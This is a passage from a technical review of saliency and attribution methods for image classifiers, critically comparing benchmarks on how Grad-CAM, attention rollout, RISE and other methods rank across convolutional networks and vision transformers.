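ViT-Tiny with rollout scored best in all three runs and in eight of the nine classes, although it was the least accurate classifier. Swin-Tiny scored closer to the convolutional networks, which Jia and colleagues interpret as evidence that the readout method matters more than the architecture family.

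### Could the networks' sensitivity explain the gap?

Deletion scores from different networks are not normally comparable, but the controls here remove much of that concern. Deleting pixels in random order gives nearly the same score on all four networks, as does RISE, so ViT-Tiny is not simply more fragile than the others. Differences in accuracy don't explain the gap either, because on 140 images that all four networks classified correctly, rollout scored 0.216 and the Grad-CAM pairings scored 0.452 to 0.554.

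Comparing each method with random deletion on the same network avoids this objection. Deleting pixels in rollout's order left ViT-Tiny with less than half the score that random deletion did. Grad-CAM's order was about as good as random on the two convolutional networks and only slightly better on Swin-Tiny. So in this experiment rollout identified important pixels, and Grad-CAM mostly did not.

This holds only for deletion with zeros. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, ResNet-18 had the best score, and ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny were almost tied for the worst. Zeros represent the background in a wafer map, so setting a chip to zero is a sensible way to remove it, while blurring may leave part of the defect pattern visible. But without scores for random deletion with blur, it is hard to tell how much of the reversal comes from the saliency maps.

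### Distance from the decision, or size of the grid?

Grad-CAM did badly, but perhaps because its maps were coarse rather than because of distance from the decision. ViT-Tiny used 4×4-pixel patches, so its rollout map had 16×16 cells. Swin-Tiny's final grid had only 2×2 cells, and ResNet-18 and DenseNet121 also shrink a 64×64 image to 2×2 if they keep their usual strides. A map with four cells can at best identify the correct quarter of a wafer. Jia and colleagues describe ResNet-18's maps as nearly the same blob in the upper left corner whatever the input, which such a coarse grid could plausibly produce.

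They acknowledge that grid size and distance vary together in their experiment and tried to separate the two by applying Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny. The maps scored 0.492, about the same as random deletion (0.480), and they concluded that the method mattered, not the finer grid. However, they took the map from the last encoder layer. If they used that layer's output, the patch tokens had no gradient and the map was blank, as in the example they print. A blank map will score about the same as a random one on any network. Applying Grad-CAM before the last attention step would be a fairer test.

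Grad-CAM is also probably no further from the decision than rollout. Apart from its final ReLU, Grad-CAM is exact for a head with average pooling and one fully connected layer. The ResNet-18 in this study appears to have such a head, since its parameter count fits one fully connected layer on 512 pooled features. Rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks and the class weights. If distance were measured by how much of the final calculation a method leaves out, Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 should have outperformed rollout.

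Two other results don't fit the simple form of the hypothesis. The attention of ViT-Tiny's last block is closest to the decision, but it scored 0.367, worse than the 0.211 for rollout over all the blocks. RISE, which doesn't use the network's internals, beat every other method. Jia and colleagues reply that the hypothesis applies only to methods that do use them. RISE also has an advantage in this test because its masking procedure is nearly the same as the one used to compute the deletion score.

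Jia and colleagues never tested Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny with the same internal method in working form, so the gap between their results could come from the network, the method or the grid. Swin-Tiny does show that a transformer can have a head that suits Grad-CAM. MMPretrain suggests using Swin's final normalisation layer for Grad-CAM. In the standard design, only pooling and a fully connected layer follow that layer, so the exactness proof applies there as it does to ResNet-50.

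Averaging each rollout map into 2×2 cells and scoring it again would directly test the effect of the grid. If the score rose to about 0.48, the finer grid would explain the advantage. If it stayed well below that, the hypothesis would have much better support.

### The order reverses on photographs

Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, with networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The task was to tell defective items from good ones, and the scores come from 200 defective items and one training run:

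| Network and method | Deletion | RISE, deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 |

Rollout now has the worst deletion score, and Grad-CAM beats RISE on all three networks with a spatial grid. Jia and colleagues suggest that pre-training and ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy may be responsible. They think the result limits the hypothesis rather than refutes it.

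The task may also be distorting the scores. Average probabilities of 0.85 to 0.94 during insertion mean that the networks usually classified the image as defective while most of it was still missing. The missing pixels may themselves register as a defect. If so, deleting the real defect would only replace it with another, and RISE's masked images would provide little information because nearly all of them would look defective. The objection about comparability is therefore much stronger on this dataset than on the wafer maps, and the reversal is weak evidence either way.

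## Do rankings of explanation methods carry over from convolutional networks to other families?

Most comparisons of explanation methods use convolutional networks. Rao and colleagues, for example, tested seven such networks and left vision transformers to later work. Someone who chooses a method for a transformer because it did well on ResNet-50 assumes that methods rank in roughly the same order on both. Two benchmarks have tested this assumption, and their results seem to disagree at first.

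### Three networks ranked by fidelity

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* compares VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 using IDSDS, a single-deletion test designed for comparing networks. Scores are highest on VGG-16 and lowest on ViT-B/16, but Hesse and colleagues describe the ranking of the methods as fairly stable across all three networks. They also tested two methods designed for transformers on ViT-B/16. Attention rollout ranked in the middle, and a version of relevance propagation tied for first with Integrated Gradients using a uniform baseline.

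Hesse and colleagues show these results only in a plot, without a rank correlation, so "fairly stable" is hard to compare with other studies. The top-ranked method also changes, from Grad-CAM or a close variant on networks with high scores to Integrated Gradients on networks with low scores.

The ViT may score low because its patches are harder to rank, as with the deeper ResNets, and not because its maps are worse. It is the most accurate of the three networks, at 81.43%, and after fine-tuning it loses only 18.2 points when the most damaging patch is removed, compared with 23.0 for ResNet-50.

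### Eight networks ranked by localisation

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods on eight networks and found much weaker agreement. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet in which objects are outlined, and explained the class each network predicted. Eleven of the methods work on all eight networks.

Their main measure of localisation is the Pointing Game. A map scores a hit if its single brightest pixel falls inside a rectangle drawn around the object, and the score is the share of images with a hit. The rectangles are large, covering 59% of the image on average, so a random pixel hits about 0.6 of the time. (Nishankar and colleagues measured 0.61.)

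| Network | How it combines information | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention between all patches | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | attention within small windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| PVT-v2 | attention to a shrunken copy of the grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
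| MaxViT-S | attention within blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| MobileViT-v2 | convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM scores 0.98 on ResNet-50 but 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, slightly below chance. Integrated Gradients drops to near chance on four of the transformers but does well on both EfficientViTs. Attention rollout works only on ViT-B/16, where it scores 0.64, so its brightest pixel is hardly more informative than a random one.

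Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and correlated the rankings for every pair of networks. The mean rank correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where identical rankings would give 1 and shuffled rankings give about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

### Scoring against the object's outline

A score of 1.00 in the Pointing Game says little about the rest of the map. Any compact map with its peak near the centre of the photograph will hit most of the rectangles. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also used the Energy-Based Pointing Game, which measures the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline:

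$$\mathrm{EBPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, \text{object}} M_p}{\sum_p M_p}$$

The objects cover 18% of the image on average, so a uniform map scores about 0.18. The table compares Grad-CAM with VarGrad, the variance-based variant of SmoothGrad:

| Network | Pointing Game, Grad-CAM | Pointing Game, VarGrad | Energy-based, Grad-CAM | Energy-based, VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
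| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, so at least 40% of the attribution lies outside the object. Grad-CAM's lead over VarGrad disappears on MobileViT-v2 and shrinks from 0.29 to 0.12 on Swin-B. VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's dominance was largely an artefact of the rectangles. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because Grad-CAM still leads clearly on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S.

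The energy-based score is also biased toward maps with high contrast. If a map has the value 3 on an object that covers 18% of the image and 1 everywhere else, it scores 0.54/(0.54 + 0.82) = 0.40. Squaring every value leaves the order of the pixels unchanged but raises the score to 1.62/(1.62 + 0.82) = 0.66. VarGrad uses squared differences, which may partly explain why it scores 0.58 on ResNet-50 while SmoothGrad, which averages the same gradients, scores 0.46.

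### Which methods and networks break the agreement?

The mean of 0.35 covers all 28 pairs of networks, and 21 of those pairs don't include ResNet-50. It is therefore mostly a measure of how well rankings carry over from one transformer to another. The next table gives the rank correlation of each network with ResNet-50, calculated from the published Pointing Game scores:

| Compared with ResNet-50 | All 11 methods | Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ |
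|---|---|---|
| PVT-v2 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Swin-B | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | −0.15 | 0.33 |

Rankings from ResNet-50 carry over fairly well to most of the transformers but not at all to the two EfficientViTs. Leaving those two out raises the mean correlation over all pairs of models from 0.35 to 0.63. On EfficientViT-B2, the disagreement comes almost entirely from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, since the other nine methods keep nearly the same order as on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ alone causes most of the disagreement, and the correlation without it is 0.73.

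This pattern doesn't match the division between convolutional networks and transformers. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S are transformers, but they end in a grid of features, as ResNet-50 does. A ranking of explanation methods on ResNet-50 is probably a better guide to transformers like these than to transformers that classify from a class token.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise. On ViT-B/16, three gradient methods score 0.64 or 0.65, close to chance, so their order means little. The number of images is also in doubt. Scores counted over 1,000 images should round to odd and even hundredths about equally often, but all 33 scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are even hundredths, as they would be with 50 images. With 50 images, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, so Grad-CAM's result on EfficientViT-B1 might not differ from chance. Noise lowers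 rank correlations, so the true agreement could be higher than 0.35.

The benchmark also includes only one convolutional network, so it can't show how much rankings differ between convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The networks in the benchmark range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

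### Why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT

Ordinary attention compares every token with every other token, so its cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. Linear attention avoids this. It replaces the softmax over pairs with a simple function φ of each token's query q and key k, so that the sums over all tokens need computing only once:

$$o_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)\, v_j^\top}{\phi(q_i)^\top \sum_j \phi(k_j)}$$

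The output at every position i uses the same two sums. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this spreads information over the whole grid, so the final features no longer stand out where the object is. For 20 images, they measured how much feature strength varies across the grid, relative to its mean. The variation was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad find the object on EfficientViT-B2 at least 90% of the time, so the network still seems to depend on the object. The failure is therefore probably due to Grad-CAM's assumptions rather than the classifier. Flat features don't fully explain it, because Grad-CAM's maps for EfficientViT are among its most concentrated, with a sharp peak in the wrong place. The measurement doesn't show where that peak comes from.

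The classification head could also cause the failure. Nishankar and colleagues used networks from the timm software library and applied Grad-CAM to the feature maps just before the head. In timm, EfficientViT's head applies another 1×1 convolution and a nonlinearity to those maps before averaging them. The gradient can therefore differ between positions, and Grad-CAM's averaging discards those differences, as it does in a convolutional network without pooling. Applying Grad-CAM to the maps that feed directly into the pooling would show whether the head or the attention causes the failure. Both networks in the test have the same design, so the results can't establish that linear attention always causes the failure.

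### Why Grad-CAM++ is unstable

On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ has a Pointing Game score of 0.49, although plain Grad-CAM scores 0.93 with the same features and gradients. Its maps also change drastically when the image changes slightly. Nishankar and colleagues measured this with Max-Sensitivity, the largest relative change in the map over three slightly altered copies of the image:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
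|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Swin-B | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.29 | 1.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.94 | 17.18 |

A few extreme images dominate the last figure. In a repeat with 100 images, Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a median of 2.03, a mean of 18.1 and a maximum of 523. Plain Grad-CAM had a mean of 0.27 in the repeat, compared with 1.94 originally. The repeat used different code, which Nishankar and colleagues consider a separate warning about reproducibility.

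They attribute the instability to a division. Grad-CAM gives each feature map the plain average of its gradients, while Grad-CAM++ weights each positive gradient by a ratio of higher derivatives of the class score Y:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y}{\partial A_{ij}^3}}$$

If the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel, α becomes very large. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens under global attention because the sum has many terms with different signs, while under windowed attention it has only a few. This is consistent with the results, in which the method is stable on Swin-B and PVT-v2 but unstable on ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S.

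The division is a convincing cause, but the part about attention doesn't match the formula. The sum runs over every position in the feature map regardless of the kind of attention the network uses, so windowed attention doesn't shorten it.

The signs of the features offer another explanation. With average pooling and one linear layer, the second and third derivatives of the logit are both zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Grad-CAM++ therefore uses the exponential of the logit as Y. With g as the logit's gradient at one position, the formula then simplifies to

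$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}\sum_{a,b} A_{ab}}$$

and the software in the main experiment uses this version for every network. The weight depends on the product of g and the sum:

| g times the sum | α |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| −1.9 | 10 |
| −2.1 | −10 |

The denominator in Grad-CAM++'s weights is 2 plus g times the sum of a feature map's values, where g is the gradient. In ResNet-50 it is always at least 2, because the last feature maps come out of a ReLU and are never negative, and Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients. Swin-B's features can be negative, but it applies a linear head to pooled features, so g times the sum is exactly what one feature map adds to the logit. With 1,024 maps contributing to the logit, a single contribution close to −2 should be rare. ViT-B/16 has negative features and no such head, so nothing keeps the denominator away from zero. This explanation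 doesn't depend on global attention, but it fits MaxViT-S less well, because that network also ends in average pooling.

The failure of Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 also looks worse in the Pointing Game than in the energy-based version, where Grad-CAM++ scores 0.44, well above the floor of 0.18 and second only to Grad-CAM among the six methods tested. Its brightest pixel is often in the wrong place, but much of its attribution still falls on the object.

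### How much do the two benchmarks disagree?

Hesse and colleagues ranked methods by fidelity, while the mean of 0.35 is about localisation. Nishankar and colleagues did measure fidelity too, but their results are of little help. Their test for differences between methods, the Friedman test, yields a statistic χ² that leads directly to the mean rank correlation between networks. With k = 11 methods and N = 8 networks,

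$$\bar r = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}$$

For the Pointing Game this gives (3.46 − 1)/7 = 0.35, which matches the published figure. For the other measures it gives:

| Measure | What it measures | χ² | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | how concentrated the map is | 61.6 | 0.74 |
| Max-Sensitivity | stability | 36.8 | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | localisation | 34.6 | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | fidelity | 22.9 | 0.18 |
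| Faithfulness Correlation | fidelity | 8.6 | −0.02 |

The methods' Faithfulness Correlation scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.57), so the metric's rankings are unrelated from one network to the next, as random rankings would be. This lack of agreement is not evidence that fidelity fails to transfer. Rankings by sparseness, which describes a map's shape and not its quality, carry over best. A method that produces compact maps on one network tends to produce them on others.

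The treatment of signs is another difference, because Nishankar and colleagues score absolute values, which harm the better methods under IDSDS. Hesse and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 show how far this can rearrange a ranking:

| Method | Signs kept | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.213 |
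| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Saliency map | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.070 | 0.103 |

(Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, RISE and the saliency map have no negative values to lose.)

Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline drops from first place to fifth. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.46, about the same as between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 in the Pointing Game, so one processing step can change a ranking as much as a change of architecture does. Nishankar and colleagues treated all eight networks alike, so this step doesn't by itself explain why the rankings differ between networks, but it does mean that the two benchmarks rank different versions of some methods.

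The choice of networks also affects the result. Hesse and colleagues tested nothing like EfficientViT, which accounts for most of the disagreement. For the one pair that both benchmarks cover, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the rankings correlate at 0.48, or 0.73 without Grad-CAM++, which isn't far from "fairly stable".

### ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP on photographs and medical images

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and the image half of CLIP, a model that learns by matching images with text. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets, ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks.

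A different method came first on each network. SmoothGrad led on ResNet-50 but came tenth on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM led on ViT-Base, came second on CLIP and fourth on ResNet-50. Occlusion led on CLIP. The rankings also depended on the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's average rank was 2.67 for photographs and 7.78 for CT scans, while on ViT-Base it was 2.17 and 4.00. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should take the architecture into account.

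Averaging the measures hides a clearer pattern, though. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* lists the separate scores for ImageNet, and these give the following rank correlations between networks:

| Measure | ResNet-50 and ViT-Base | ResNet-50 and CLIP | ViT-Base and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Performance information curve | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
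| Deletion | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Infidelity | 0.43 | −0.29 | 0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

(The performance information curve is a variant of the insertion test that starts from a blurred image. Infidelity compares the change in output that a map predicts with the actual change after adding noise. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image does.)

Methods keep almost the same order on all three networks under insertion, but not under sensitivity. Infidelity scores barely differ between methods, so their rankings are mostly noise. Under deletion, the rankings on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base mostly agree. The main exception is Grad-CAM, which comes last on ResNet-50 and fourth on ViT-Base.

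The stable ranking under insertion supports Hesse and colleagues, but it may partly arise because insertion probably gives higher scores to solid patches, which Grad-CAM produces on every network. In that case, a method could keep its rank even if its fidelity changed.

Several details weaken the benchmark's overall ranks:

- **A measure that counts twice.** Two of the six measures, the performance information curve and a version based on accuracy, have identical scores throughout the supplement, although they should measure different things. Grad-CAM comes first on both for all three networks on ImageNet.
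- **Ranks that don't match.** On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best average rank in the paper (2.67), while the supplement gives it 4.50 and puts guided backpropagation first with 3.83.
- **A method that does nothing.** Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, which a standard ViT doesn't have. On ImageNet, its insertion and deletion scores on ViT-Base and CLIP are the same as the plain gradient's.
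- **A perfect score for stability.** Occlusion has a sensitivity of exactly 0.000 on ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its fixed sliding window, but a fixed window doesn't stop the map from changing when the image changes.

Kowsar and colleagues describe both ViT-Base and CLIP as ViT-B/32 and attribute the different rankings of explanation methods to training. But according to the supplement, the ViT for ImageNet used patches of 16 pixels and CLIP used patches of 32, so patch size may also have affected the rankings.

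The medical results are even weaker. On two of the ten datasets, ResNet-50 assigned practically all test images to a single class, according to the supplement, and the performance information curve is 0.500 for every method on those two. On data like these, a change in a method's rank may reflect a poor classifier more than the method itself.

### ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a modern design

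ConvNeXt can help to separate the effect of convolution from the effects of the other differences between ResNet-50 and a transformer. It keeps the convolutions and residual connections of a ResNet but, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes, replaces ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, and batch normalisation with layer normalisation. If rankings depended mainly on convolution, those for ConvNeXt should agree with those for ResNet-50.

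In the best available evidence, rankings agree less between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a ViT. For RISE and the seven unfiltered methods that Muzellec and colleagues scored, the rank correlation is −0.09 between their version of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, but 0.46 between ResNet-50 and the ViT. Most of the ConvNeXt scores are close to zero, so their order is unreliable, but they provide no evidence that a ranking carries over just because both networks are convolutional.

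Other tests on ConvNeXt cover too few methods to give a ranking:

- **Grad-CAM and RISE.** On 500 ImageNet photographs with ConvNeXt-Tiny, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* reports insertion scores of 0.588 for Grad-CAM and 0.541 for RISE, and deletion scores of 0.229 and 0.240. Grad-CAM is slightly better on both, whereas RISE beat it on ResNet-50 in Muzellec and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different settings, so the reversal may not be due to the architecture.
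- **Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM.** *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compares them with a new method on ConvNeXt-Base, using photographs of birds and pets. The new method has the best insertion and deletion scores, but Score-CAM overlaps best with the objects' outlines.
- **FovEx.** *FovEx* (2024) introduces a method that beats its rivals on all five measures for two ViTs but on only three of five for ConvNeXt-Base.

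Score-CAM's good overlap doesn't make it a faithful method for ConvNeXt, since Jiang and colleagues' cross-tests suggest that its maps misreport what ConvNeXt-T uses.
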